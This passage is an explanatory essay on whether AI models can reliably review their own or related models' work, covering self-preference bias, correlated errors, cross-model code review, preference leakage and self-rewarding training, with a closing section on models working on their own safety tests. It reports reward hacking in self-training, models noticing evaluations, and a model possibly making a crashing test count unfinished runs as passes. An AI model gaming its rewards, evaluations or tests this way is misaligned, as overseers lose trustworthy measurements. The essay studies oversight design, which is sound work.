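Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, which scores medical conversations partly on subjective matters such as tone. GPT-5 gave itself almost five points too many out of 100, relative to how it scored other models. A panel of models provided the reference judgments, since no program can check tone. Pombal and colleagues also looked at only the criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet had failed, which is their closest comparison to Roytburg and colleagues' control. GPT-5 wrongly marked itself as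 meeting these criteria about 1.5 times as often as it did Claude.

Some judges also favoured other models from their own family. On the programming problems, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass a failed solution by gpt-oss-120b as one by an unrelated model. When gpt-oss-120b judged GPT-5's solutions, the ratio was about nine, which was higher than its ratio for its own code. A company that replaces its reviewer with another model from the same family may therefore keep much of the bias.

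As with self-attribution bias, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet reasoned for longer on the instruction test. When Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step, some became less biased and others more biased.

A warning in the prompt may also do nothing. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reminded a small Llama model about self-preference before it compared its news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. The reminder corrected none of its biased votes. Directly changing the model's internal activity corrected up to 97% of them but also disturbed many votes that had been right.

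### Do authorship labels matter?

If a reviewer is biased towards work it recognises, telling it who wrote the work could make the bias worse. Pombal and colleagues asked nine models to guess which outputs were their own. On the programming problems, the average ratio was 1.9 for outputs the models recognised and 0.7 for those they did not. This is only a correlation, and recognisable outputs may differ in other ways.

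Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labels directly in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest difference, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly. The self-preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues accounted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

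They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them raised their ratings for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

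Khullar and colleagues appear to contradict this. They showed models insecure patches in a fresh context, with prompts that named the model itself as the author, named another model, or gave no author. The average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

The two results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, while half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of putting the patch in the model's own earlier turn. Chae and colleagues compare it with no effect, and their 4,800 ratings are enough to detect a small shift.

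The material being judged also differed. A vulnerable patch contains a specific fault that a reviewer can point to, but there is no correct answer to whether a set of story elements is original. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the feasibility score, so it did not make the judges more lenient on every criterion.

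Other tests also suggest that labels matter less for code. *The Quiet Bundling*, a study of whether AI agents favour their own company's products, gave coding agents 25 short programs to grade, each with a randomly assigned author. The agents did not give noticeably higher grades to code labelled as their own company's.

Newer models may also be less sensitive to labels. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's safety tests, includes a test of self-preference. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that card, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their ratings of a transcript by less than 0.2 points out of ten when told that Claude had written it. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias.

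*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that labelling a text "Claude" raised its scores and labelling it "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote it. Gemini also gave higher scores to work labelled "Claude". The effect of a brand's reputation can therefore look like self-preference when Claude is the judge, or like a bias against its own work when Gemini is.

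A reviewer's preference for its own work also depends on which model it identifies as. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes models that favoured themselves in ordinary use but not through an API (the interface that programs use), where they often did not clearly recognise which model they were. When researchers told a model that it was a different one, it favoured the model it had been told it was.

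An agent platform's instructions may tell a model its name. In the code-change pipeline, the company can leave the author's and reviewer's names out of what review-agent reads, while keeping them in the log. Hiding the names is easy, but it will not stop a model from recognising its own style.

### What a fresh context repairs and what it leaves

The largest self-attribution effects occurred when the change appeared as the reviewer's own earlier turn. A fresh context removes that condition, but it does not necessarily make the reviewer much better at finding mistakes.

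In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. The same model then reviewed this work, either in the session that produced it or in a new one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect review scores 100%.

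| Review | F1 | Difference from a fresh session with only the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, only the work | 28.6% | – |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% | Not statistically significant |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% | Not statistically significant |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | Statistically significant |

The clearest result is that a second review in the same session found fewer of the planted errors and raised more false alarms than a review in a fresh session. The fresh review beat a single review in the original session by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

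That conclusion depends on excluding one run of same-session reviews. Song excluded it because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they might not have been the model's unedited output. With that run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why Song found a small difference while Khullar and colleagues measured large changes. Khullar and colleagues asked a model to rate its own patch, including its own mistakes. Song planted errors and asked a model to list them, so the model had less reason to treat them as its own decisions. A model could also rank whole patches well without being able to find each fault in them.

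Another experiment that Song cites comes closer to isolating the effect of ownership, because Tsui tested 14 open-source models on identical errors placed either in the model's own output or in outside text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. The models did not use extended reasoning, so the figure may not apply to current agents.

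For the code-change pipeline, this is enough reason to give review-agent a new session for every review. Review-agent should receive the change and the company's requirements as ordinary input, without dev-agent's conversation. In Song's experiment, reviewers who saw the original request scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is a weak reason to withhold the requirements. A revised change should also go to a new session, because second reviews in the same session did poorly.

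Starting a fresh session doesn't remove the model's blind spots or any malicious comment in the change. When Song combined the findings of two fresh reviews by the same model, together they covered only 42.7% of the planted errors. The figure could be higher or lower for the model's own mistakes, depending on how often one copy overlooks the errors that another makes.

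## Does a different model make a better reviewer?

A copy of the author's model tends to miss what the author missed, so the obvious remedy is a different reviewing model. Suppose dev-agent writes 100 faulty changes. A reviewer that catches 80% of them, regardless of which faults the author had trouble seeing, lets 20 through. A reviewer that shares the author's blind spot on 60 of the changes misses all 60. If it catches 80% of the other 40, it misses 8 more and lets 68 through in total.

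A second reviewer with the same blind spot adds little. It would catch most of the eight faults that the first one missed outside the blind spot, but it would miss the 60 inside, so about 62 would still get through. A reviewer without the blind spot could be much less able and still do better than the copy, since it would only have to catch more than 32 of the 100 faults.

These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm a poor reviewer does by rejecting or damaging good changes. They also rest on the assumption that a different model has different blind spots, which is often only partly true.

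### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models that each get 90% of questions right will usually agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

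Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same answer, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as chance predicts, negative if they agree less often, and 1 if they always agree.

For example, suppose two models each answer eight out of ten questions correctly. Each question has four options, and each model assigns all its probability to one option. By chance, both models are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and choose the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, so chance agreement is about 0.653.

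| Where the models go wrong | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same two questions, same wrong answers | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Same two questions, same wrong answer on one | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Same two questions, different wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Different questions | 0.6 | −0.15 |

An older measure, error consistency, gives the first three cases the same score because the models fail on the same questions. Distinguishing these cases matters for review because, when both models would get a question wrong, the reviewer has a reason to object to the author's answer only if its own mistake would have been different.

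Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own. The judged models' accuracy explained some of this, but the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

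*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same pattern when models checked solutions to problems. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more often it accepted that model's wrong answers. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions and the most from a checker in another model family.

### Does another developer's model make different mistakes?

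In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face. They also estimated how much of the agreement was associated with a shared developer, a shared base architecture and higher accuracy.

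| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 71 | 349 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Average agreement observed | 60% | 42.3% |
| Extra agreement with the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Extra agreement with the same architecture | No data | 7.6 points |
| Extra agreement if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

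The random baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the reviewer misses a tempting mistake just as surely as one that comes from shared training data.

Choosing another developer's model therefore reduces the overlap, but choosing two of the most accurate models increases it. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Both studies date from 2025 and use multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how much current coding agents overlap.

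Different models also make similar errors on forecasting questions without multiple-choice options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

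That figure overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work on other forecasts, so the comparison is rough.

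Correlated errors also limit what a company gains by adding reviewers. If each pair of n judges has an error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives their value as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. A correlation of just 0.2 reduces ten judges to the equivalent of about three and a half. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an equivalent of 3.51 for ten open-weight judges. Using different models reduced the overlap in errors but left much of it, with an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

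*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. Together, the judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output when the versions disagree. An experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that human teams working independently still made many of the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the exercise with 23 models and three programming languages. The failures clustered in a few kinds of bug that recurred across versions. Combining three versions was still more reliable, on average, than using one.

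### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other

Overlapping errors suggest that a different reviewer will help less than hoped, but they don't show what happens in an actual review. In July 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested such reviews in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. A reviewer then read each draft, without running it, and returned a final program. Hidden tests checked whether the drafts and final programs worked.

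| Author | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Pass rate before and after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 71.6% → 89.7% | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 0.022 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% → 91.4% | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 0.046 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which looks only at tasks where the review changed the outcome. Each is the probability of a split between fixes and breaks at least as uneven as the one observed, if the two were equally likely. Xiang and colleagues then corrected for multiple comparisons. Three of the four reviews had a statistically significant effect, and one of those effects was harmful.

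The pass rates after the two cross-model reviews, 89.7% and 82.8%, did not differ significantly after correction, so Xiang and colleagues don't claim that one order produces better final programs. They found that each review changed the pass rate of the model that wrote the programs.

The most useful comparison for separation of duty is between reviewers of the same drafts. GPT-5.5 had 33 failing drafts. Claude fixed 26 of them, and GPT-5.5 fixed 21 on a second pass. GPT-5.5 could correct most of its own mistakes when asked to look again, so those were not true blind spots. Claude had only ten failing drafts. Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of them, but GPT-5.5 broke ten more working programs.

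GPT-5.5's harmful reviews may be partly due to its instructions, which always required it to return a complete program, even when the draft needed no changes. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding a running median with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether to intervene before it writes anything. In the code-change pipeline, review-agent only approves or rejects changes, so it could delay a good change but couldn't break it by itself.

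Some of the fixes also had little to do with spotting errors in reasoning. In one successful review, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading GPT-5.5's program.

### Planted errors

Song's October 2026 experiment is closer to ordinary review, because the reviewers listed problems instead of rewriting the work. Besides the four same-model conditions described earlier, it had six in which GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed Claude's work. Each model reviewed it both with and without the original request. The ten conditions totaled 900 sessions.

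| Reviewer | F1 with only the work | F1 with the original request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

None of the six cross-model conditions differed significantly from a fresh Claude session that saw only the work. The averages also combine kinds of work on which the models scored differently. Claude scored highest on code, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On documents, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

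The best argument for a different model comes from combining reviews. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, significantly more than the 42.7% found by two fresh Claude reviews. But on the 29 items where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

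A problem with the scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. The scoring program matched each finding to a planted error partly by looking for Korean keywords. In the run used for this comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. Some of Claude's correct findings may therefore have received no credit. When Song made a similar comparison using published data from another benchmark, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

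Song corrected the study after its first version. Besides the run of same-session reviews of doubtful origin, Song excluded 14 cross-model calls that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. The first version had counted these calls as reviews that found nothing. Counting them that way lowers GPT-5.4's score with the request from 32.3% to 30.9%, which is still statistically indistinguishable from Claude's. Song also corrected the labels of two same-model conditions and removed some case-study percentages that could not be reproduced.

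Different models also raise different false alarms. By Song's keyword count, 9.4% of the cross-model reviewers' false alarms came from gaps or biases in their own knowledge. In most of those cases, the reviewer said a feature or tool mentioned in Claude's work didn't exist.

### A result that did not survive correction

Small experiments of this kind can easily produce misleading results. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested a review pipeline on eight files with planted defects. OpenAI's Codex looked for logic errors and Google's Gemini looked for security problems. In some versions, each model then made a second pass, either with or without the other model's findings. Kwon ran each version three times per file, for 24 runs per version.

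Two passes without the other model's list found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. The p-value of 0.017 assumes that all the runs were independent, but the three runs on each file were not, because a defect that is easy to find once is usually easy to find again. Across the four versions tested, all three runs gave the same result in 21 of 32 cases.

When the results were counted by file, two passes did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If neither version were better, a five-to-zero split in either direction would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value for a comparison with a rival review tool likewise rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon withdrew the claim that either difference was significant.

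Kwon also retracted the idea that models find more when they see a list from another model family. Pipelines with access to the other model's list found the defect in 18 runs and those without it in 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Kwon kept a modest finding that a second pass never lost a defect the first pass had found, but added only two or three detections, all in the same file. Two versions with identical first-pass prompts differed by more than that, finding the defect in 15 and 20 runs. Kwon estimates that a convincing test would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect.

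The significance tests in the other two studies don't have this flaw. Song averaged repeated reviews of the same item before testing, and Xiang and colleagues used one result per task in each condition.

### Why an able reviewer can still miss the error

A model that can answer a question correctly may switch to a wrong answer after reading someone else's. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested 48 pairs drawn from 12 open-weight models. The models in each pair reviewed each other's work on mathematics, general knowledge, coding and reasoning tasks.

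One question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. There are 11, the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own, but when it reviewed Llama's solution, it copied the incomplete list and answered 10.

This happened often. When the author got a question wrong that the reviewer could answer alone, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with the stronger model as reviewer, and 17% with the weaker one. The two models had different blind spots, but much of that advantage disappeared once the reviewer read the author's work.

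Review is often measured by how much it improves the author model's accuracy, which can hide the fact that the reviewer would have done better alone. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's reviews raised Llama's accuracy by 33.2 percentage points, but Qwen3-8B answering alone was 6.4 points more accurate than Llama with those reviews. Of the 96 combinations of author and reviewer, only nine were significantly more accurate than the stronger model working alone. Similarly, in the coding experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude's reviews brought GPT-5.5's pass rate to 89.7%, slightly below Claude's own 91.4%.

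The models did better when they answered separately than when one reviewed the other's answer. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small program to choose between the two separate answers, using information such as each model's confidence. Its choices were 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one. However, the program had to be trained on questions with known answers, and on code it was not significantly more accurate than the stronger model alone.

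Telling the reviewer to write its own answer first did not help when the author's answer was already in the prompt. For the code-change pipeline, the company would have to ask review-agent for its own list of requirements and likely failures in a separate call before it sees the change. If that list includes "the bank may have accepted the payment without replying", a later step can check the change against it. Zhang and Shrestha tested complete answers, so it is uncertain how well lists would work. When they showed reviewers both answers in a third call, the reviewers recovered many correct answers but also returned to many of their own wrong ones.

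### Independence against ability

A review that can change the work helps only if it fixes more than it breaks. If the author's error rate is e, the reviewer fixes a share f of the bad drafts and it breaks a share b of the good ones, the review improves accuracy when

e × f > (1 − e) × b

The better the author model, the harder it is for a reviewer to fix at least as many programs as it breaks. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 10 of the 116 coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of those failures. Those fixes would have offset breaking about 3% of Claude's 106 working programs, but GPT-5.5 broke 12%.

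Zhang and Shrestha found similar harm when a weaker model reviewed a stronger one, with significantly worse final answers in 22 of 48 cases. The risk grew with the difference in ability. Answers got worse in 10 of the 13 pairs in which the model that wrote the answer was at least 14 percentage points more accurate than its reviewer. Closer pairs gave mixed results, and the reviewers that helped were mainly those that left correct answers alone.

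A model's own test scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it reviews. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both then reviewed answers from Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, which had got 786 right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini fixed 93 errors and broke 66 correct answers, finishing with 813 right. Anthropic's older Haiku 4.5 fixed 98 errors but broke 122 correct answers, finishing with 762. The reviewer from another developer did better here, though a single comparison can't show that the developer was the reason.

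The choice also depends on what happens after a rejection. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and solved 52. Three reviewers then each accepted or rejected the same solutions, and Gemini could revise each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | Correct answers rejected, out of 52 | Correct after revision |
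|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 52 |

The gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the gain from self-review and the difference between the two gains were not. The weakest reviewer accepted nearly everything, so it did no harm, but it doubled the cost.

If a rejection blocked an answer, as it would in the code-change pipeline, the ranking would change. Gemini would have let through 7 wrong answers and gpt-oss-20b 21. A company worried about double payments might therefore prefer Gemini, even though it would also hold up about a third of the good changes. Gemini, reviewing its own answers, would have caught more errors than gpt-oss-20b, which is the opposite of what the blind-spot arithmetic predicts. However, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which made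 it look more lenient.

A weaker reviewer can be useful if the author decides what to do with its advice. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' answers in reasoning and alignment tasks. The stronger model can ignore bad advice. Gemini ignored its own in 15 of the 18 cases where it had wrongly rejected its correct answer. But the author can also ignore valid objections, so this arrangement does not separate duties, even though it may improve the work.

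Good evidence can also make up for a lack of ability. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had weaker models judge whether coding agents' patches solved the intended problems. When given structured evidence that nobody had checked, the reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. Guo and colleagues then chose the better of two evidence formats for each reviewer and tested the reviewers with those formats on 122 new cases. Five of the six reviewers improved on both counts, and two judged every case correctly. Larger reviewers were not consistently better. Guo and colleagues see potential in weak reviewers when official test results settle whether a patch is correct, but a company doesn't have those tests for its own new software.

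A second pass by the same model may be enough when most of its errors are slips it can correct by looking again. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures this way for an extra $0.12 per task, compared with $0.25 for a review by Claude. A second pass by Claude over its own drafts added cost without raising the pass rate, and a review by GPT-5.5 made the results worse.

These experiments measure honest mistakes. They don't test whether a different model would resist a hidden instruction that fooled the author, or reject a harmful change that the author made because of a fault in its training. A company could reasonably choose a different model for those reasons even if it catches no more ordinary bugs. The company could limit the harm from a weaker reviewer by letting it block changes but not rewrite them.

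For ordinary mistakes, the company can try several reviewers on dev-agent's own changes and count what each one fixes, breaks or wrongly rejects. Bui and Mai show how to save money by checking mainly the cases where the reviewers disagree, since only those can show which is better. But such a comparison doesn't reveal mistakes the reviewers share. When Bui and Mai compared two review procedures on 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore, the procedures disagreed on only five. Checking those five proved that the procedures were equally accurate, but recalculating all 48 showed that each had been right only eight times.

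## What happens when a model grades its own training or safety tests?

If review-agent approves a bad change, the company has one more bad change, and Model A writes the next one as it would have anyway, but a grader's mistake during training alters the model itself.

Training has the same three roles. The model proposes several answers to a question. A grader reviews them by scoring each one or choosing the better of two. The training program then enforces the verdict by adjusting the model's weights to make answers like the approved ones more likely. This enforcer is ordinary software that accepts any grade it receives, so the grader's judgement is the only one in the process. A model that grades its own answers is both proposer and reviewer.

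Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of a model's answers hide a gap in the reasoning behind confident wording, and that the grader scores these answers 10% higher than sound ones. In a simplified training process, each round makes answers more common in proportion to their scores. The odds of getting a bluffing answer are then

odds after t rounds = (5/95) × 1.1ᵗ

After 30 rounds, bluffing answers would grow from 5% of the total to about 48%. Outside training, a reviewer with the same bias would approve too many of them, but they would still make up only 5% of what the model writes.

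Random grading errors do less damage than consistent ones, which accumulate, because random errors push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out. When a model grades itself, the habit that produced its bad answers may well affect its grading too. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which self-improving models learn to satisfy their own preferences instead of getting better at the task.

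### Models as their own source of reward

The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used AI feedback to make a chatbot less harmful. The model answered harmful requests, then used written principles to criticise and revise its answers, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In a second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, and its choices replaced human labels in training. People still wrote the principles and judged which answers were helpful.

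Yuan, Pang and colleagues went further in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them itself and learned to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones. The improved model then repeated the process. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the win rate may overstate the improvement.

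AI feedback is now a normal part of training. Anthropic used reinforcement learning (training by reward) from both human and AI feedback to train Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

Two experiments from 2025 show how a self-generated reward can stop tracking quality. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a model attempt each mathematics problem many times and rewarded it for giving its most common answer. At first, accuracy rose about as much as in training with the true answers. With longer training it collapsed, because a model can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Stopping early helped, as did taking the labels from an earlier, fixed version of the model or training on easier problems.

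In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues rewarded a model for being confident in its answers. When a frozen copy of the model measured that confidence, the model learned to raise its score by adding a second problem that it had already solved. This did not happen when the grader changed along with the model. Freezing the grader backfired here, though it had helped in the other experiment. In both experiments, the reward did not reveal the failure, and the researchers could see it only because they had problems with known answers.

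Many tasks have no answer key, so another remedy is to use several graders. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different model families on their test of simple instructions. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, but some bias remained. Including good judges mattered more than including different families. A company that used such a panel in training would pay for five gradings of every answer.

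### Preference leakage

A model can also be too closely related to another model to grade it fairly. Companies often train a small, cheap model on answers written by a large one. If the large model later judges the small one, it may reward habits that it taught. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this problem and defines it in terms of three models: a *data generator* that writes the training examples, a *student* that learns from them, and a *judge* that scores the student. Preference leakage occurs when the student gets a higher score from a judge related to the generator than from an equally capable but unrelated judge.

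They count a judge and a generator as related if the two are the same model, if one inherits from the other through further training of the same weights or by learning from the other's output, or if both belong to the same model family.

The researchers gave 30,000 prompts to each of three generators: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each generator's answers. The generators then judged the trained copies against each other, in pairs, on two sets of questions.

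To measure leakage for a pair of generators i and j, let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i. The excess for student i is

(WR(i, i) − average) / average

where the average is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The *preference leakage score* is the mean of the excesses for the two students. For example, if each student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%.

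The leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. If both judges were equally biased, a score of 23.6% would mean that each gave its own student about 62% of the wins. The Llama and Gemini pair also showed strong leakage, at 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost none, at −0.1% and 1.7%. All the large scores involved Gemini, most likely because GPT-4o and Llama favor similar answers and Gemini favors different ones. If so, leakage depends on the particular models as well as on which model trained each student.

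Further tests, using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, varied the relationship between generator and judge.

| Relationship | Who judged | Average leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The generator itself | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | The model that had taught the generator | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | The model that had taught the generator | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
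| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student, and the preference was almost as strong after these two generations of training. The low score in the last row may make an older relative look safer than it is, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker models, and a judge that chose at random would have a leakage score of zero.

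The amount of leakage also depended on how the student learned. It averaged 23.6% when the student imitated the generator's answers, but 5.2% when the generator chose between two existing answers and the student learned from those choices. The second arrangement is closer to a model grading a training run. However, the experiment covered only one round of such training, and a self-rewarding model goes through several.

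Li, Sun and colleagues mixed the generator's answers with human writing or other models' answers. Leakage grew with the generator's share, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was stronger for programming and writing than for mathematics.

The ways of counting parties discussed earlier don't account for this. Suppose the company in the code-change example trains a small open model on Model A's fixes, makes it the new dev-agent and keeps Model A as the reviewer. The two agents now have different weights, families and developers, so a check based on any of these would count them as two parties. An auditor would also need to know where the training data came from, which most developers do not disclose.

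Hiding which model wrote each answer would not help much either, because the judges were bad at recognising their own students' answers. When shown one answer at a time, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. But a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up a recognisable style, and the judges may have responded to it without being able to identify it.

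The researchers then had another model paraphrase the answers to remove stylistic features. This cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A separate test, with GPT-4 as the judge and human verdicts as the standard, measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on GPT output than wrongly favoured their rivals. Paraphrasing did not reduce this difference.

| Remedy | Excess of errors in the students' favour (percentage points) |
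|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A changed prompt | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration, the only remedy with a large effect, uses a separate set of examples to adjust the judge's scores for bias. The company could do something similar by having people grade a sample of dev-agent's changes and comparing their verdicts with Model A's.

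### A model that works on its own safety tests

Safety test results help a developer decide whether to release a model, though the tests do not directly change its weights. Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the system that measures its capabilities.

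Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent aims of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. The second reason is circular to the extent that it relies on tests the model had helped to repair. But Anthropic also had results from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs. A third, Apollo Research, decided not to give a formal assessment after preliminary tests in which the model often wrote that it seemed to be in an evaluation.

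Neither reason covers honest mistakes. Anthropic itself warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. For instance, a model asked to fix a test that keeps crashing might make the test count unfinished runs as passes. It could do this without any hidden aim, and a second copy of the model might not flag the problem.

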